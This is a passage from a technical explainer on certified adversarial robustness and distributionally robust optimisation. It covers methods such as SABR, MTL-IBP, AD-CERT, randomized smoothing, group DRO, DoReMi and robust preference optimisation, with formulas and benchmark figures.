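The true worst-case loss lies between the loss that PGD finds and the loss that IBP computes. Recent methods train on a loss between these two. This training loss is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the worst-case loss, but that doesn't weaken the final certificate, because a separate verifier produces it after training.

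SABR, from 2023, runs PGD to find a high-loss point in the ball, then applies IBP to a small box around that point instead of the whole ball. The box has radius τε, where ε is the ball's radius and τ is between 0 and 1. Smaller boxes give narrower intervals, so training puts less pressure on the network to be simple. The method reduces to adversarial training at τ = 0 and to IBP training at τ = 1.

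MTL-IBP, from 2024, computes both losses on the full ball and averages them:

(1 − α) · (loss on the PGD example) + α · (IBP loss)

(This α is unrelated to the slopes in CROWN.) Useful values can be very small because the IBP loss is so much larger. Melis and colleagues varied α between 0.0005 and 0.05 in a similar loss on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes. As α decreased, clean accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack rose steadily. Certified accuracy rose at first, then fell sharply because the verifier could no longer handle the networks.

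Their own method, AD-CERT, changes the adversarial half of the loss and keeps the usual IBP loss as the other half. It first trains a teacher network with ordinary adversarial training. A student with the same architecture then learns to match its probabilities on PGD examples to the teacher's probabilities on the clean image. Melis and colleagues proved that the adversarial half has the same gradients as adversarial training with the teacher's probabilities in place of the label.

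With ordinary labels, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the correct class's score and the others grows, so no finite gap minimizes it. With a teacher that gives probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is lowest at a gap of log 9, about 2.2. Melis and colleagues suggest that this finite target makes the loss smoother and easier to combine with IBP.

On CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255, AD-CERT reached 79.21% clean and 65.08% certified accuracy, compared with 67.49% and 55.99% for IBP. At ε = 8/255 the differences were much smaller: AD-CERT reached 53.69% clean and 35.84% certified accuracy, and IBP reached 48.51% and 35.28%.

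Adversarial training produced teachers that were hard to certify. At 8/255, the teacher had 73.55% clean accuracy and 41.99% accuracy under AutoAttack, but α,β-CROWN could not certify any of the first ten test images with 1,000 seconds for each. The student had 36.69% accuracy under AutoAttack, less than one point above its certified accuracy, so nearly every image was either certified or successfully attacked. Its clean accuracy was almost 20 points lower than the teacher's.

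### Comparing methods across the whole trade-off

The differences between these methods depend a lot on their settings. CC-DIST, which also learns from an adversarially trained teacher, has a published certified accuracy of 64.60% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. When Melis and colleagues reran it with their own teacher and the settings for AD-CERT, it reached 59.80%. This drop is larger than the differences between most of the recent methods.

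Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared ranges of settings. A setting belongs to a method's Pareto front if no other setting improves clean or certified accuracy without lowering the other. For each of four methods on each benchmark, they ran an automatic search with 300 training runs on the same seven-layer convolutional architecture, then verified the best networks with α,β-CROWN.

No method was best in every setting. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet at 1/255, SABR was the best choice for high clean accuracy and MTL-IBP for high certified accuracy. At 8/255, the older IBP and CROWN-IBP had the highest certified accuracy among networks with higher clean accuracy, while SABR and MTL-IBP did better when certified accuracy was the priority, but all the differences at this budget were small.

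Better tuning also improved most methods over their published results. CROWN-IBP gained the most on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, where its clean accuracy rose from 67.60% to 76.33% and its certified accuracy from 57.11% to 60.94%. Recent work had dropped the gradual change of κ from the training schedule, and restoring it was important.

The table compares these results with AD-CERT's, which the study didn't include. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy. For each retuned method, the table uses the setting with the highest certified accuracy among those Kaulen and colleagues list.

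| Method | CIFAR-10, ε = 2/255 | CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, ε = 1/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBP, retuned | 69.18% / 55.99% | 50.98% / 35.35% | 32.12% / 21.60% |
| CROWN-IBP, retuned | 76.33% / 60.94% | 52.47% / 34.41% | 30.82% / 22.20% |
| SABR, retuned | 80.15% / 64.44% | 54.93% / 34.96% | 40.61% / 28.86% |
| MTL-IBP, retuned | 79.87% / 64.54% | 54.18% / 35.27% | 39.75% / 30.67% |
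| AD-CERT | 79.21% / 65.08% | 53.69% / 35.84% | 40.06% / 28.19% |

The two groups used separate training set-ups, so differences of half a point mean little. At 2/255, AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP is about that size, and its clean accuracy is slightly lower. Most of AD-CERT's 9-point advantage over IBP therefore seems to come from mixing an attack with the bound, which SABR and MTL-IBP already did. On Tiny ImageNet, retuned SABR beats AD-CERT on both measures. Melis and colleagues' claim to the best certified accuracy among ReLU networks was true of the results they compared with, but it no longer holds after this retuning.

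At 8/255, certified accuracy for ReLU networks has risen by less than 4 points since Gowal and colleagues reported 32.04% in 2018. SortNet, which doesn't use ReLUs, has the best result at this budget in Melis and colleagues' comparison, 40.39%. Its architecture guarantees that no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, which limits the attacker's effect without any relaxation. SortNet does worse than the recent ReLU methods at the smaller budgets, with 56.94% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

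Many of these figures are probably too high for new images. As is common in this field, Kaulen and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy on the test images. When they repeated the CIFAR-10 searches using held-out training images, the results were worse at 2/255 for every method and almost always worse at 8/255. The certificates are still valid, since each is a proof about a particular image, but a smaller share of new images would receive one.

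## Proving robustness by adding random noise

Relaxations and interval bounds follow a perturbation through every layer, so they need the network's parameters and lose precision or speed as the network grows. Randomized smoothing treats the network as a black box. It runs the network on many copies of an image, each with fresh random noise, and takes a vote. The winner provably stays the same within an ℓ2 ball around the image, and a more one-sided vote gives a larger ball. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the guarantee that most later work uses.

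### The smoothed classifier and its radius

Take any classifier f, called the base classifier. The smoothed classifier g is

g(x) = the class c that maximises P( f(x + ξ) = c ), with ξ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Here ξ is Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel value independently with standard deviation σ. Suppose that f returns the top class with probability at least p_A and any other class with probability at most p_B, where p_A is at least p_B. Then g returns the same class for every image within an ℓ2 distance of less than

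R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a standard normal variable falls with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. The other classes together can't have more than 1 − p_A of the vote. Using that as p_B and writing p for p_A gives the common form

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

With σ = 0.5, a p of 0.9 gives a radius of about 0.64, and a p of 0.99 gives about 1.16.

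### Why the guarantee holds

Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and all we know about f is that it returns A with probability p on noisy copies of x. An attacker moves the image to x + δ, which shifts the noisy copies too. For the proof, we find the worst possible f, the one that returns A as rarely as possible on the shifted copies while still returning it with probability p on noisy copies of x.

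This f should return A at the points where the density of the moved cloud is lowest relative to the density of the original one. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result about statistical tests, shows that no other choice is worse. For two Gaussian clouds of the same width, the ratio of the densities depends only on how far a point lies in the direction of δ. The worst f is therefore a linear classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Around x + δ it returns A with probability

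Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

Class A wins the vote as long as its share is above one half, which is guaranteed when ‖δ‖₂ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of length 0.5 leaves A with at least 61% of the vote, and one of length 0.64 can reduce its share to 50%.

Nobody can prove a larger radius from the vote alone, because the worst f is itself a possible base classifier. Lecuyer and others had earlier derived guarantees from differential privacy, and Li and others from information theory, but both gave smaller radii for the same vote. For a linear base classifier, R is the exact distance to the decision boundary. A deep network's boundary is rarely the worst-case plane for every direction of attack, so the smoothed network may be robust well beyond R.

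### The sampling procedure

We can't compute p exactly for a deep network, so the procedure estimates it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used these steps and settings:

1. Choose σ, and a probability of error α, here 0.1%.
2. Run f on 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most frequent class.
3. Run f on 100,000 new noisy copies and count how often that class appears.
4. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound p, which exceeds the true probability with a chance of at most α.
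5. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Step 3 uses new copies because a class can win a small vote by luck, and reusing those votes to estimate its share would then give too high a number.

For a typical image, the uncertainty from sampling reduces the radius only slightly. If 90,000 of the 100,000 copies agree, the bound is about 0.897 and the radius at σ = 0.5 falls from 0.64 to 0.63. With 900 votes out of 1,000, the radius falls to about 0.55.

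Sampling restricts the provable radius most for images on which f is almost never wrong. If all n noisy copies get the same answer, the best lower bound on the probability of that answer is α^(1/n), so the radius can't exceed σΦ⁻¹(α^(1/n)). At σ = 0.5, this limit is about 1.23 for 1,000 samples, 1.60 for 10,000 and 1.91 for 100,000, even if f gives the same answer for every input, which makes g robust to any change. The first tenfold increase in samples raises the limit by 30%, and the second by only 19%.

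An ℓ2 radius also guarantees less robustness to ℓ∞ changes than it may seem to. Changing every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 produces a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of 1.74, so a radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of up to about 3/255. Guaranteeing the full 8/255 requires a p of about 0.9997 at σ = 0.5. For a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph, the same radius guarantees robustness only to ℓ∞ changes of less than half a grey level.

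A deployed system that only needs a label can use far fewer noisy copies of each image. With 100 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues' prediction procedure took 0.15 seconds on ImageNet and reached 65% accuracy. It abstained on 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it abstained on 1%. An attacker can exploit this by moving an image within the certified ball to a point where the two leading classes nearly tie. The smoothed classifier is still correct there, but the procedure will often abstain.

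### What σ trades

The radius is proportional to σ, but more noise also hides more of the image, which lowers p. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) reports certified accuracy for one pretrained model on CIFAR-10. With σ = 0.25, certified accuracy was 57.0% at a radius of 0.5 and zero at a radius of 1, which is larger than any radius the paper's 10,000 samples could certify at that noise level. With σ = 1, it was 32.2% at a radius of 0.5 and 19.3% at a radius of 1.

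Larger pictures tolerate more noise. Shrinking a photograph from 224 to 56 pixels a side averages blocks of 16 pixels, which divides the noise by four, so a noise level σ that ruins the small picture may leave the large one recognisable.

The best σ differs from image to image, but choosing it separately for each image can invalidate the proof. The proof compares the votes on the original and altered images under the same noise, and an attacker who alters the image might also change the choice of σ. Sun and colleagues solve this by using one smoothed classifier to choose σ and then another to label the image. The certified radius is the smaller of the radius within which the choice of σ can't change and the radius within which the label can't change at that σ.

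This method is a compromise between noise levels. On ImageNet, it certified 60.6% of images at a radius of 0.5 and 17.0% at 2.0. In the same comparison, a simpler model with a fixed σ of 0.5 certified 64.4% at the smaller radius, and one with a fixed σ of 1 certified 24.0% at the larger. Choosing σ per image is useful when a single system has to cover both radii.

### Training on noise, or removing it first

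The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if f classifies noisy images correctly. At σ = 0.5, the noise on an ImageNet photograph has a length of about 194, a hundred times longer than most of the perturbations it protects against. Ordinary classifiers are not trained on such images, so Cohen and colleagues trained f on images with the same Gaussian noise, which requires a new network for each σ.

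In 2020, Salman and others proposed denoised smoothing, which puts a denoiser in front of a pretrained classifier. The denoiser and classifier together serve as the base classifier in the theorem, so the proof doesn't change. Two years later, Carlini and others used an existing diffusion model as the denoiser, without training anything. A diffusion model can remove noise at many levels, and they picked the level that matches σ. They denoised in one step because repeating the step is slow and lets errors build up.

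Even a good denoiser loses information, which lowers accuracy. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) reports that BEiT-large, the pretrained classifier in this set-up, has 88.6% accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images. Sun and colleagues measured 74.4% after adding noise with σ = 0.5, denoising the images and taking a vote over the predictions.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trace part of the loss to the denoiser's mistakes. When it misjudges the noise, its output differs from the real images the classifier was trained on. They use a sign step, as in FGSM, to search for noise that makes the classifier fail after denoising, then fine-tune the classifier on the results. This is adversarial training applied to the noise instead of the image, and the certificate still comes from the vote.

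### Results on ImageNet

The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet at four ℓ2 radii, using the best σ for each radius. The last three rows are from Hedayatnia and colleagues.

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on noise (Cohen and colleagues, 2019) | 49% | 37% | 19% | 12% |
| Diffusion denoiser, pretrained classifier | 62% | 54% | 30% | 13% |
| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on denoised images | 68% | 59% | 39% | 22% |
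| Diffusion denoiser, classifier fine-tuned on the worst noise found | 74% | 64% | 40% | 29% |

(Cohen and colleagues' own table lists σ = 0.5 for the radius of 2.0. This must be a slip, since 100,000 samples can't certify more than 1.91 at that σ.)

Hedayatnia and colleagues claim that the last row is the state of the art, and its figures are the highest among the recent results discussed here. But they tested only 100 images, so a figure of 74% has a standard error of more than 4 points, and the 6-point lead over ordinary fine-tuning could be partly luck. Most of the progress since 2019 came with diffusion denoisers and larger classifiers, while the theorem stayed the same. On CIFAR-10 with a smaller classifier, a 2019 method that trains on adversarial examples for the smoothed classifier still did slightly better at a radius of 0.5, with 63.4% against 62.8%.

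Smoothing scales to such models because the proof depends only on the vote. A deeper network or a new kind of layer only makes each run slower, and a more accurate network usually gives a larger p. The developer also doesn't have to restrict the network to make it easy to verify. Smoothing also works with other kinds of noise, including random changes to tokens or to images and text together, though each kind needs its own proof.

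Smoothing is no longer the only certified defence shown to be feasible on full-size ImageNet, as it was when Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2019. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) lists several networks whose design limits how fast their output can change, which gives a proof without sampling. The best of these, LipNeXt, has two billion parameters and 41.2% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.14. The far smaller ResNet-50, when smoothed, reached 56.1% at that radius, but it needed 2,000 runs per image, while LipNeXt needs one.

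### The cost of sampling

Certifying one ImageNet photograph took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, so the 500 images they tested needed about 15 hours on one graphics card. Diffusion denoisers add computation to every run. Sun and colleagues, using a newer card and a tenth as many samples, needed 14 seconds for each small CIFAR-10 image, and 23 seconds when they also chose σ for each image.

*RRISE* (2026) describes methods that stop sampling once the radius has settled, or that use fewer samples on easy images. These methods reduce the average computation but still need many noisy runs. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a calculation on the network's output probabilities. They report needing nearly ten times less computation, without training on noise, while keeping the formal guarantee.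 The theorem needs a true lower bound on p, so the guarantee holds only if the calculation that replaces the votes provides one.

### Cheaper certificates with marginal guarantees

Zargarbashi and colleagues propose ProxC, a method that saves more computation but gives a weaker guarantee. It replaces the full certificate with a proxy, a quick test on a single noisy copy of the image. The image passes if the network's score for the predicted label is above a threshold λ.

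To set λ, the developer collects a few hundred unlabelled images of the kind the system will receive and runs the full certificate on each. An image that passes can't become a false approval, because its label provably can't change within the radius r. The developer then chooses the lowest λ at which the proxy approves few enough of the other images. For n images and a tolerated rate α of false approvals, the condition is

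(1 + uncertified images approved) / (n + 1) ≤ Φ( Φ⁻¹(α) − r/σ )

The right-hand side is stricter than α because an attacker can also try to make the proxy approve. Approval is a yes-or-no function of a noisy image, so the argument behind the smoothing theorem limits how much a perturbation of length r can raise the probability of approval.

With α = 5%, σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, the right-hand side is 1.6%, so among 500 images the proxy may approve at most seven that lack a certificate. At r = 0.75 it is 0.08%, which is less than 1/501, so the only permitted proxy rejects everything. A variant that draws many samples while setting λ can reach this radius, and each later approval decision still needs only one noisy copy.

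On ImageNet with a ResNet-50, the proxy had 41.7% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.25, compared with 53.6% for full smoothing. At a radius of 0.5, it had 28.0%, compared with 47.6%. Zargarbashi and colleagues describe the approval step as needing 1,950 times less computation, but the system still takes a vote over 50 copies to choose the label, so the total falls from 2,000 runs to 51, a factor of about 39. A developer can also run the full certificate whenever the proxy rejects an image. This recovers the approvals that full smoothing would give, but at a radius of 0.14 it reduces computation by a factor of only 2.4.

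Cohen and colleagues' certificate applies to one image. Apart from a 0.1% chance of a sampling error, no perturbation within the radius changes that image's label. ProxC's guarantee is marginal, meaning it holds on average over future images. At most 5% of them will be approved even though an attacker has changed their label. The 5% is a share of all images, including those the proxy rejects. At a radius of 0.5 the proxy approved 29% of images, so the guarantee allows about one approval in six to be false. The measured rate of false approvals was much lower, at 0.26% of all images.

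The 5% limit also applies only on average, so the rate may be higher for a rare class. It may also exceed 5% overall if the images in use start to differ from those used to set λ. The guarantee holds only if the attacker doesn't control which clean images arrive, so it doesn't cover someone who keeps sending images from a class on which the proxy does badly. ProxC is therefore a poor basis for trusting the label of any particular image. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest it for auditing large datasets, for monitoring, and for deciding when to run the full certificate, where a known rate of mistakes is tolerable.

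## Training against shifts in the data distribution

Adversarial training, relaxations and smoothing all deal with single inputs that an attacker alters. A model can also fail because its inputs as a whole differ from its training data, even if nobody has tampered with any of them. People may, for example, ask a chatbot about a topic that was rare in its training text. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) prepares a model for such shifts by training against the worst distribution in a set 𝒬:

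min over θ of max over Q in 𝒬 of E_Q[ L(θ, x, y) ]

The adversary in this formula chooses a whole data distribution Q instead of a perturbation δ, and it need not represent a real attacker. The choice of the set 𝒬 matters as much here as the choice of norm does for single inputs. Three kinds of set are common.

- A Wasserstein ball lets the examples move, including to places where the training set has none. It suits small changes in the inputs themselves, such as those from a new camera.
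- An f-divergence ball lets the adversary make some training examples more frequent and others less, but never create new ones. It suits a population in which rare cases may become common and nobody knows in advance which ones.
- A set of mixtures of known groups suits a developer who can name what may shift.

### Moving the examples

The radius ρ of a Wasserstein ball limits the average cost of moving the training examples. *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training* (Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi, 2017) uses the squared Euclidean distance as the cost of moving an image, and makes the cost infinite if the label changes. With 100 images and ρ = 0.25, the adversary may move every image a distance of 0.5, or move one image a distance of 5 and leave the other 99 unchanged.

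For deep networks, this problem is intractable at an arbitrary ρ. Sinha and colleagues therefore replaced the budget with a price γ, which gives each image x its own search:

φ(x) = max over z of [ L(θ, z, y) − γ‖z − x‖² ]

Training minimises the average of φ. Each iteration takes several gradient steps on z and then updates the parameters at the resulting point, much as in PGD training, but it needs no projection because the penalty keeps z near x.

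A large enough γ makes the search easy. If the gradient of the loss with respect to the image changes by at most K per unit of distance, the loss curves upwards by at most K, while the penalty curves downwards by 2γ. When 2γ is greater than K, the expression in brackets has a single peak, and gradient ascent finds it. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ ≥ K, for a wider class of penalties. A single peak also satisfies the condition in Danskin's theorem, so the parameter update uses the right gradient.

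For a loss of z² and one training example at x = 1, the penalized loss is z² − γ(z − 1)². With γ = 3, it peaks at z = 1.5, where the loss is 2.25 and the squared distance from x is 0.25, giving 2.25 − 3(0.25) = 1.5. With γ = 1, it simplifies to 2z − 1, which grows without limit, so no worst point exists.

The certificate follows from a duality result. For any ρ and γ,

worst average loss within the ball ≤ γρ + average of φ

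In the example with γ = 3, the bound at ρ = 0.25 is 0.75 + 1.5 = 2.25, which is exactly the worst case. At ρ = 4 the bound is 13.5, but the true worst case is 9. The certificate is tight at the shift the search produces and becomes looser away from it.

The method therefore covers only small shifts. A high γ keeps the moves short, so the bound is tight only for small ρ. A low γ allows longer moves, but the search may then stop at a peak that isn't the highest. If it does, the computed φ is too low and the bound may be false. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that at low γ their method becomes a heuristic, like its competitors.

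The certificate has other limits. Extending it from the training set to new data adds a statistical error term, which Sinha and colleagues admit may be too large for security-critical uses. The network must also be smooth. The slope of a ReLU jumps at zero, so no finite K exists, which is why they used a smoother unit. Even then, the search had a single peak for only 98% of the training images in their MNIST experiment.

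The certificate also applies to attacks with a fixed budget ε for each image, as in PGD training. If every image moves by at most ε in ℓ2 distance, the average squared distance is at most ε², so the shifted dataset lies inside the Wasserstein ball with ρ = ε². A certificate for that ball, computed on the test images, therefore bounds their average loss under such an attack.

Sinha and colleagues trained networks on MNIST with FGSM, PGD and their own penalty method, at matched budgets. All the networks had at least 99% clean accuracy. The one trained with the penalty resisted PGD attacks best at small budgets but did worse than the others at large ones.

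### Reweighting the examples

The best-known f-divergence is the KL divergence, which TRADES uses to compare two predictions. In DRO it compares the adversary's weights q₁, …, qₙ on the training examples with their original weights p₁, …, pₙ, which are usually all 1/n. If example i has loss ℓᵢ and the adversary pays a price τ for each unit of divergence, the inner problem is

max over q of [ Σ qᵢℓᵢ − τ·KL(q ‖ p) ]

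This has an exact answer. Let q*ᵢ = pᵢ·exp(ℓᵢ/τ)/Z, where Z = Σ pᵢ·exp(ℓᵢ/τ) makes the weights add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives ℓᵢ = τ·log(q*ᵢ/pᵢ) + τ·log Z. Substituting this for ℓᵢ turns the expression in brackets into

τ·log Z − τ·KL(q ‖ q*)

Only the second term depends on q, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the adversary's best choice is q = q*. The worst case is then τ·log Σ pᵢ·exp(ℓᵢ/τ), known as log-sum-exp. If the divergence has a fixed budget ρ, the developer adds τρ to this expression and minimises over τ.

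The price τ acts as a temperature. With four examples whose losses are 1, 1, 1 and 5, it has this effect:

| Temperature τ | Weight of the hard example | Average loss under the new weights | KL divergence from equal weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain averaging | 0.25 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.33 | 2.33 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.84 | 0.47 |
| Near 0 | 1.00 | 5.00 | 1.39 |

The formula is exact for any network and requires no search over pixels. But if the loss of 5 comes from a wrong label, training at τ = 2 puts 71% of the weight on a mistake. *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this sensitivity to outliers as a known weakness of DRO and cites DORO, a 2021 method that discards a fraction of the examples with the highest losses. This helps with wrong labels but can also discard the rare cases that DRO should protect.

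### Known groups

A developer who knows which attributes may shift can rule out implausible reweightings. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, let the adversary choose any mixture of m known groups. The worst mixture puts all its weight on the group with the highest average loss, so group DRO minimises the loss of the worst group. Their algorithm keeps a weight q_g for each group and repeats these steps:

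1. Pick a group at random, with equal chances, and draw a training example from it.
2. Compute the example's loss ℓ and multiply the group's weight by exp(η·ℓ), where η is a step size.
3. Rescale the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. Take an ordinary gradient step on the example, multiplied by its group's weight.

Suppose there are two groups, η is 0.01, and one group's loss stays 1 higher than the other's. After 100 draws from each, the higher-loss group's weight has risen from 0.5 to 0.73. An earlier algorithm switched to the groups with the highest loss at each step, but Sagawa and colleagues found it unstable in some settings. Training with gradual weight changes takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training.

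They tested it on Waterbirds, a dataset they built by placing photographs of birds on new backgrounds. Most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so a network can classify most images correctly from the background alone. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. An ordinary network's accuracy was 97.3% on average but only 60.0% on its worst group.

Group DRO alone did not reliably solve the problem. A large network can memorise every training image, including those 56, without learning to recognise waterbirds on land. The loss is then near zero for every group, so reweighting the groups has little effect. Sagawa and colleagues therefore kept the networks from fitting the training data perfectly, either by stopping training early or by raising the penalty on large parameters, on Waterbirds from 0.0001 to 1. The table gives test accuracy on the worst group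 for ordinary training and for group DRO. CelebA involves recognising hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and MultiNLI involves judging whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another.

| Regularisation | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 60.0% / 76.9% | 41.1% / 41.1% | 65.7% / 66.4% |
| Strong penalty | 21.3% / 84.6% | 37.8% / 86.7% | no improvement |
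| Early stopping | 6.7% / 86.0% | 25.0% / 88.3% | 66.0% / 77.7% |

Regularisation by itself made ordinary training worse on Waterbirds and CelebA. A network that can't fit everything has to give something up, and ordinary training gives up the rare group because it hardly affects the average. Group DRO gives up a little average accuracy instead, at most 3 points in these experiments. (On Waterbirds it helped by 17 points even with standard settings, so the failure there was only partial.)

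Models also generalise worse to small groups, so Sagawa and colleagues added C/√n to the loss of each group, where n is the number of examples in the group. With C = 2, this adds 0.27 for a group of 56 and 0.04 for a group of 3,000. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%.

A simpler alternative is to sample every group equally often. With all methods tuned, equal sampling reached 88.0% accuracy on the worst group of Waterbirds, compared with 91.4% for group DRO. On the worst group of MultiNLI, it reached 64.8%, below ordinary training, while group DRO reached 77.7%. Equal sampling is worth trying first, but it fails when some groups are much harder to fit than others.

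Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for test examples. It also assumes that the distribution within each group stays the same after deployment. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) relaxes this assumption by allowing the distribution within each group to be uncertain as well.

### Topics in language modelling

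Group shifts carry over to text more easily than norm balls do, because changing the proportions of documents doesn't require altering any words. Oren, Sagawa and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* that a language model can get worse at one kind of text when developers add another kind to its training data. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word, which is lower for a better model. A model trained on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews. When the training data was 10% reviews and 90% news, perplexity on reviews rose to 43. They kept the number of reviews constant in such mixtures, so the added news caused the increase.

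Topic CVaR automatically sorts the sentences into ten topics and lets an adversary multiply any topic's share by up to 1/α. With an α of 0.2, each share can grow up to fivefold. If three topics have shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 and losses of 60, 40 and 30, the adversary raises the first topic's share to its limit of 0.5, gives the second topic the remaining 0.5, and gives the third nothing.

Oren and colleagues also had to change the loss. News is harder to predict than restaurant reviews, so the loss on news stays higher even for an excellent model, and an adversary that chooses topics by raw loss concentrates on news. They subtracted from the loss an estimate of each topic's inherent difficulty, taken from a simple model that predicts each word from the previous one.

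Topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points in the 10% mixture. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on hotel reviews, which were not in the training data. When Oren and colleagues let the adversary choose individual sentences instead of topics, perplexity rose above 80, because the worst case could consist entirely of garbled sentences.

### Choosing a pretraining mixture

Developers of large language models have to decide how much web text, code and other material to train on. Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023) used group DRO to choose these proportions in *DoReMi*. They kept the weights that the adversary assigned to each data source and discarded the robust model.

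DoReMi first trains a small reference model on a default mixture of domains. It then trains a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO over the domains. The loss is the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's, computed for each token with negative values set to zero. A domain gets more weight if the reference model has learned it and the proxy hasn't. A domain of random strings gains little weight because both models have a high loss on it, so the excess is small. DoReMi then averages the weights over the run and uses the averages to sample data for the large model.

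Xie and colleagues tested this on the Pile, a public collection of text from 22 domains, with small models of 280 million parameters and a large one of 8 billion. In the training mixture, the share of Pile-CC, which is general web text, rose from 11% to 61%, while the share of arXiv papers fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model's average accuracy on five question-answering and text-completion tasks was 6.5 points higher than with the default mixture. It reached the default's final accuracy in 2.6 times fewer training steps, and finding the weights took 8% as much computation as training the large model. Perplexity improved on all 22 domains, including those whose share shrank.

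These results don't show that DoReMi's domain weights are the right ones. With a 1-billion-parameter proxy, DoReMi favoured a different web collection, OpenWebText2, over Pile-CC. That proxy was worse than an ordinary model of its size on every domain, though the domain weights it produced still helped the 8-billion-parameter model. The improvement also depends on the baseline, and the Pile's default proportions were a heuristic choice. On another dataset, where the baseline sampled all domains equally, the first round of DoReMi roughly matched the baseline's accuracy, and only a second round improved on it.

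Later comparisons have been less favourable to DoReMi. *Aioli* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024) trained models of 160 million parameters on six combinations of domains and found that no existing method, including DoReMi, consistently beat equal sampling on average perplexity. It attributed this to the methods' assumptions about how domains affect each other. DoReMi's update implicitly assumes that training on a domain lowers the loss on that domain only, so it ignores any benefit that training on programming forums, for example, has for code. *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility* (2025) found that DoReMi with three different starting mixtures did worse than UniMax, a simple rule that samples domains as evenly as possible while limiting how often it repeats data from small ones.

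The weights also depend on the proxy. *DoGE* (2023) reports that DoReMi gave CommonCrawl 27% with a proxy of 60 million parameters and 38% with one of 82 million or 124 million. *Harnessing the Potential of Optimizing Data Mixtures via Bayesian Domain Reweighting* (2026) reports that DoReMi's weights oscillated during training, and that finding them took over 87 times as much computation as the paper's own Bayesian method. Both research teams were proposing competing methods, so they had a reason to look for weaknesses in DoReMi.

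*DataFlex* (2026) gives some contrary evidence. On a 3-billion-parameter model, DoReMi lowered log perplexity from 3.409 with natural proportions to 3.358. It also raised accuracy on MMLU, a four-choice exam, from 25.17% to 25.62%, but this gain means little because both scores are close to the 25% expected from guessing.

DoReMi should therefore be compared with equal sampling that limits repetition, a baseline it often fails to beat. Other recent work on mixtures includes *GRAPE* (2025), which adjusts the mixture for robust performance across several target tasks. *Olmix* (Chen, Lo and colleagues, 2026) develops a mixing framework and validates it at scale for the open model OLMo 3.

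### Preference training

After pretraining, developers often train a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where people preferred one answer to the other. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, compared with a fixed reference model. Its loss on a pair is −log σ(m), where σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)) and the margin m measures how far the model has moved towards the preferred answer. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the robust version, which minimises the expected DPO loss under the worst distribution of pairs in a divergence or Wasserstein ball.

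*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to the same loss, so that training doesn't simply follow the majority. Suppose 90% of people prefer answer A to answer B and a minority group of 10% prefers B. Ordinary DPO minimises the average loss at m = log 9, about 2.2 in favour of A, where the loss is 0.11 for the majority and 2.30 for the minority. Minimising the worst group's loss gives m = 0 and a loss of 0.69 for both, so the model favours neither answer. Whether that is fairer depends on the question. If the 10% are annotators who misread the prompt, their error has stopped the model from favouring the correct answer.

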